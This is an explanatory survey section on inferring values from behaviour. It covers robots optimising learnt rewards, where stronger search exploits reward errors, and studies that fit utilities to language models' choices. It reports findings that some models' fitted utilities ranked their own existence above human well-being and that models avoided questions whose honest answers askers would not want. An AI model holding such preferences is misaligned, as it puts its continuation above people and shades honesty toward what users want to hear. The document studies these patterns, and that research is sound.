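Hard search against the learnt reward did worse than the copied policy in every row. Hard search against the true reward did better than the copied policy in all but the hopping task, so in those other tasks the learnt reward caused the poor results. With a reward learnt from one person's comparisons, the robot failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, often pulling at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. Yet this reward had correctly predicted 97% of the comparisons held back for testing.

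Searching through more plans magnifies errors in the learnt reward because the highest-scoring plan tends to be one whose score is too high. If 256 plans are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, the top plan will score about 2.8 standard deviations above average without being any better.

Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how far this can go. Let σ be how widely the scoring errors vary across the plans, and s how unevenly the planner weights them. The true gain from searching can fall short of the apparent gain by at most

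σ × s

If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best 64 of 256 plans, s is 1.7, compared with 16 if it picks only the top plan. Picking only the top plan therefore makes the possible error about nine times as large, while the apparent gain only doubles, from about 1.3 to 2.8 standard deviations if the scores follow a bell curve. If σ is half a standard deviation of the scores, spreading the weight over 64 plans guarantees a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations, while picking only the top plan could lead to a loss of about 5. When σ is as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no amount of searching can guarantee a gain.

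Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure σ, because they use recorded behaviour and the planner considers plans outside it. With 500 simulated comparisons, the learnt reward for the drawer task predicted 88% of new comparisons, but its scores for the planner's plans correlated at only 0.07 with their true values. Collecting 2,000 comparisons made hard search safe for the drawer task but not for the plate task. Hard search helped in a window-opening task, where the learnt reward ranked the planner's plans much better.

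Bakshi and Bose therefore tested a cautious rule that checks the learnt reward on 100 pairs of the planner's own plans. The more often the learnt reward ranks the pairs wrongly, the more gently the planner searches, and if the reward does no better than chance, the planner doesn't search at all. When the researchers ranked the pairs by true reward, the robot succeeded in every run with the drawer and the plate and kept 86–94% of the copied policy's reward. Copying would have been slightly better in both tasks, but a robot that only copies would miss the gains from searching in tasks like the window.

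The check is less reliable when the person who supplied the original comparisons also ranks the 100 pairs. In one such test, the person and the learnt reward shared mistakes, so the rule relied too much on the learnt reward and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. Correcting for the many pairs that the person had called ties raised this to 10 of 10. Taking half of the 500 simulated comparisons for the drawer from the planner's own attempts also helped, raising the average reward under hard search from 504 to 834.

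## Language models as the observed agent

People can also try to infer the values of language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models are unusually easy to observe. Researchers can give a model the same choice thousands of times, start a fresh conversation each time so that no answer influences the next, and change a single word between attempts. But the resulting data doesn't reveal the planner, the process that leads from anything like values to an answer, and nobody has a tested account of how that process works in a language model. The words "prefer" and "utility" therefore describe patterns in the model's choices, and researchers disagree about whether they describe anything more.

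### Fitting utilities to forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from small gifts to changes in world politics. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The paper describes its method as mainly one of stated preferences, because the model reports a preference and nothing happens as a result.

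They presented each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted a random-utility model, which works like Daniel McFadden's except that each outcome's utility is a draw from its own bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0 into a probability of 0.5, 1 into 0.84 and 2 into 0.98.

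To measure coherence, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities to a model's choices between some pairs of outcomes and used them to predict its choices between others. With 500 outcomes, their default method samples roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the held-out choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% when the researchers replaced the model's answers with coin tosses. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

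This test is harder than the shopping tests that most random choosers pass, and it shows that the answers aren't noise. But any stable way of scoring sentences would pass it too. A program that always picked the sentence with the more cheerful words would be almost perfectly predictable, but that wouldn't show that it cared about world poverty. Mazeika and colleagues go further and conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. Some of the fitted utilities ranked a model's own existence above human well-being, and others implied unequal exchange rates between the lives of different groups of people. A member of the team later said in an online discussion that those exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering. An observer would then have two utility functions for the same model and have to decide which represents its values.

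### Labels and irrelevant options

Averaging over both orders can hide how a model chooses. If a model always answers "A", it picks each outcome half the time, so it appears indifferent between all outcomes in the fit. Buchanan and Foster tested for such habits in 12 models by asking them to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk.

A language model gives a score to every word or word fragment it could produce next, then converts the scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. For the seven models whose internal workings are public, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for "A" and "B" directly, so the observer knows the probability of each answer without sampling error. For the other models, they relied mostly on repeated choices.

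| Test | Scores across the 12 models (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 for every model |
| Ranks three portfolios consistently | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Nine of the 12 models gave one of two identical portfolios at least 95% of the probability because of its label or position. A score of 0.12 on the last test means the odds between two portfolios change by a factor of about 15 when a third, worse than both, is added. The first two scores are high partly because Buchanan and Foster averaged over the two orders before calculating them. An observer can therefore trust the ranking of these preferences much more than their strength, and when two portfolios are nearly equal, the label may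 decide the choice.

All 12 models avoided risk, but to different degrees. A model with the lowest estimated risk aversion would usually choose a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% over a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10%, while a model with the highest would usually choose the 6% return. So if a person asks a model to invest without mentioning risk, how much risk it takes depends on which company made it.

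### Outcomes that improve by degrees

If a ranking reflects what a model cares about, it should extend to new outcomes that contain more of the same thing. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used. They made seven graded versions of each outcome: the original, three weaker ones and three stronger ones. For example, a model that chooses a country easing its travel limits over some rival outcome should also choose the country easing them further over that rival.

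Each version competed against 30 fixed rivals, which gave 3,000 curves of seven win rates for each of 16 model configurations. On average, only 59.5% of the curves rose or held steady at every step. A version's position on the ladder still helped to predict held-out choices. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's version and one in which it didn't, a simple regression gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the steps. The models also nearly always preferred the stronger version in direct comparisons between two steps of a ladder. A model could therefore prefer step five to step four, but choose step four over a rival more often than it chose step five over that rival.

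The test is strict because a single dip fails a curve. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 60% of curves would pass. But it is lenient towards flat curves, which also pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning enabled, had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically clear trend. So at least a fifth of its curves passed without good evidence that the model was responding to the steps.

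Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with capability. Ajayi and colleagues did not see this among three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Without reasoning, the smallest had a pass rate of 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these rates to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but it lowered the rate of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

### Preferences that don't increase effort

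People often work harder for something they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) examined whether language models do the same. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: policies, and lives saved, grouped by country, religion or animal species. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt used an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two resulting pieces without seeing the promises.

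| Comparison | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and it didn't rise when the utility gap was larger. The models could do better work, and did when told to try harder. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences are not desires that motivate the models, and that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern.

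Another possible explanation is that the model doesn't believe extra effort makes the outcome more likely. Without that belief, an agent won't work harder even for an outcome it wants. The model may treat the sponsor as fiction, or have no tendency to connect the quality of its essay with what happens afterwards. Harmful outcomes made the work worse, which is some evidence against this explanation, but training against harmful requests could cause that without any such belief.

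The result also doesn't cover cases where the model's job is to choose. A model that allocates aid by picking from a list could act on its ranking even if the ranking never improves its writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

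### Choosing a task and then doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model start on the one it picked. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models.

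In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers wrote some to invite the kind of text, usually contemplative, that models produce when told to write whatever they like. Nearly every model favored these "leisure" questions most. When the asker would not want to hear the honest answer to a question, the models chose it over an otherwise similar question only about one time in seven.

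Wang and colleagues call these preferences revealed because the model must carry out what it chooses. But having to do a task is a burden only for an agent that minds doing it, and the experiment was supposed to find out whether the model does. The model may instead pick the shorter list because it is less likely to make a mistake on it, or leisure questions because they resemble text it already tends to produce. Preference and these other explanations predict the next choice equally well, but they imply different choices if the model could sort long lists without error.

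More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. For professional tasks, the evidence for such a trend largely disappeared without the models that strongly favoured options in one position. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep those models in, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but when inferring values, it matters a great deal whether a model has conflicting preferences or just tends to pick the first option.

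### Beliefs, costs and medical decisions

A choice under uncertainty also depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever it reports a probability above 20%. If its reports match its beliefs, it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it believes 40% whenever it reports 20%, it treats a missed illness as only 1.5 times as bad.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked language models for their beliefs and decisions separately. Four model configurations read patient data in four medical areas. In one conversation they gave the probability that the patient had a condition, and in another they diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then worked out which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral best explained the decisions.

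The fitted costs, combined with the stated beliefs, matched 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the configuration. The costs that the models reported when asked about their priorities matched only 24% to 58%. The fitted costs had an advantage because they were chosen to explain those same decisions. In some areas the models also deferred almost every time, which made their decisions easy to match. Still, an observer who relied on a model's description of its priorities would often have expected the wrong decision.

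Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's beliefs and costs can change independently. They told the models which costs to use and calculated how much the decisions should improve if only the costs changed. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. When they instead gave the models accurate probabilities and assumed that the costs would stay the same, the correlation was −0.26. Giving a model a probability also changed its apparent costs, making it less willing to defer.

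Refitting the costs after each change raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.75. A utility function can therefore describe the new decisions well, but these correlations don't measure how well it predicts them, because the researchers used the new decisions to refit the costs. An observer who had fitted costs under the original prompt could not have relied on those costs once the prompt included a probability.

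### Estimating the planner along with the preferences

Yamin and colleagues allowed for only one imperfection in decision-making, noise. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates several other imperfections together with the preferences. It applies its method, the Preference-Behavior Model, to three language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

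Each language model played short games with a scripted partner, whose rule the prompt disclosed. In each of up to five rounds, both players received 10 tokens and picked a number from 0 to 10. The number meant something different in each game:

- In the public goods game, it was a contribution that cost the giver money but raised the two players' total earnings.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, it was a contribution towards a threshold. If the players fell short, they risked losing part of what they had kept.
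- In the common-pool resource dilemma, it was the effort spent on extracting a shared resource, which regrew but could collapse.

The choices also changed an environmental score, which the prompt reported separately from the money. Apart from a constant factor, the utility of a result is

U = θm[(1 − θa)X + θaY] − θeq|X − Y| + θenv E

where X is the model's own earnings, Y the partner's earnings and E the environmental score. The weight θm measures how much money matters, and θa is the share of that weight given to the partner's money. A positive θeq means that the model dislikes inequality, and a negative one means that it likes it. The sizes of θm, θeq and θenv must add up to one, which fixes the scale.

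The planner has five parameters. Beta and the discount factor δ have their usual meanings. The parameter ω is the probability that the model considers only the current round, b is its tendency to repeat its last action, and ε is the probability of a lapse, in which it picks a number at random. Together they give

P(a | s) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω) p_full(a | s) + ω p_one(a | s)] + ε/11

p_full is the Boltzmann probability for an agent that considers all the remaining rounds, and p_one is the Boltzmann probability for an agent that considers only the current round. Both include the bonus b for repeating the last action.

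To see why the planner matters, suppose that in the public goods game each contributed token returns 0.4 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the model's previous contribution. Giving a token costs the model 0.6 now and earns it 0.8 in the next round. Perfect choosers who care only about money would contribute as follows:

| Agent | Before the last round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
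| Values both players' money equally | 10 | 10 |
| Selfish, considers all rounds | 10 | 0 |
| Selfish, considers only the current round | 0 | 0 |

Contributions in early rounds don't distinguish a generous agent from a selfish one that plans ahead, but contributions in the last round do. Abels and colleagues therefore varied the number of rounds, the partner's rule and the payoffs across 500 scenarios for each game. They ran 100 of these scenarios ten times each to see how much the choices varied under identical conditions.

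The method still depends on assumptions that the data can't test. Beta can't be negative, which rules out an agent that seeks the worst result. The priors also favour agents that plan ahead and choose reliably. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and planner together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them, as we would expect from the impossibility theorem for joint inference.

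### What standard tests missed

The researchers also gave the models 15 preference tests, most of them established in economics and psychology. The models make separate decisions, such as how to divide money with a partner or how much to spend on cancelling pollution permits. Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and the partner's money about equally in these tests, and gave the environment a high weight.

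In the games, the partner's share of the money weight fell to nearly zero for all three models. The weight on the environment also fell, and was close to zero for all three in the common-pool game. Inequality mattered little in either setting.

Poor planning doesn't explain the difference. Abels and colleagues used the results of the standard tests to predict choices in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for. In every combination of model and game, the language model earned more for itself than predicted.

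The games may not measure the models' values any better than the questions do. A model may treat the description of a game as an implicit instruction to win as many tokens as possible, while a question about sharing money may lead it to draw on text about fairness. Each game had only one description, so the study can't separate a stable difference in priorities from a reaction to the wording.

### Personas as a test of the method

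Abels and colleagues tried to change the agent's values while keeping its planner, which observers can't do with people, by instructing the language models to adopt personas with particular priorities. They wrote 24 personas, 23 of which had numerical targets, such as putting all the weight on the environment or dividing it equally between money, equality and the environment.

Across the three games, the estimated and target weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the standard tests. The method easily distinguished extreme personas but not similar ones. In the games, the average estimated money weight was 0.47 for a target of one third and 0.48 for a target of one half. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

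It is hard to say whether the 0.42 is an error, because a persona is an instruction in ordinary language rather than a known utility function, and the researchers decided which numbers it stood for. The model may have interpreted the words differently or followed them only in part. The estimate could also be wrong even if the model followed them perfectly. In the common-pool game, restraint often protects both the resource and the player's own earnings, so some choices are weak evidence of which of the two the player cares about. The prior's average weight on the environment is one third, and uninformative choices would leave the estimate close to that.

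Abels and colleagues therefore compared two ways of predicting choices in scenarios not used for fitting. One fixed the preferences at the persona's targets and fitted only the planner, and the other fitted both. Fitting both gave better predictions in all three games. This suggests that the models' behaviour departs systematically from the targets, but a mistake in the assumed planner could produce the same improvement.

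### From one game to another

The researchers also used the preferences and planner fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of an agent that pursued the persona's target preferences almost perfectly. The transferred estimates usually predicted the model's exact choice at least as well as this agent did, and always did so when transferred to the collective-risk dilemma. That game was also the best source of estimates for the other two, perhaps because it combines a personal cost with a shared danger. Estimates from the common-pool game transferred less well to the public goods game.

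The weights estimated in different games also agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the persona targets, and often better. The standard tests were worse at predicting the weights on money and the environment in the games. Watching a model play one game is therefore a better way to predict how it will act in a new one than relying on these tests.

But the comparison makes the transfer look somewhat better than it is. The rival agent almost never makes mistakes, so it gives every choice but the best a very low probability. A fairer rival would combine the target preferences with a planner fitted in the other game. The personas also help the transfer, because the model gets the same instruction in both games. Without a persona, each of the three models had a higher estimated environmental weight in the collective-risk dilemma than in the common-pool game.

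### How far prediction can support a claim about values

Accurate predictions of held-out choices show that a model's answers follow a stable pattern, which is enough to predict how it will answer similar questions in the same format. Successful transfer to a different task is better evidence that the pattern is general, because a habit tied to one format would usually fail there. But Abels and colleagues transferred the preferences and the planner together, so their success doesn't show that the preferences would be right on their own.

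Researchers can test the inference more directly by training known preferences into a model. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. This shows that a developer can train a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, at least for choices of this kind. The result doesn't show whether a preference that a model acquired in another way, such as an aversion to tedious work, is connected to its choices as simply.

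Researchers can also look inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome. These formulas did little better than chance for the smallest model, but for larger ones they came close to the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices. The larger models therefore contain this information, but they may not use it. If changing the internal activity also changed the model's choices, effort and advice in the expected direction, there would be much better reason to say that the activity represents a value.
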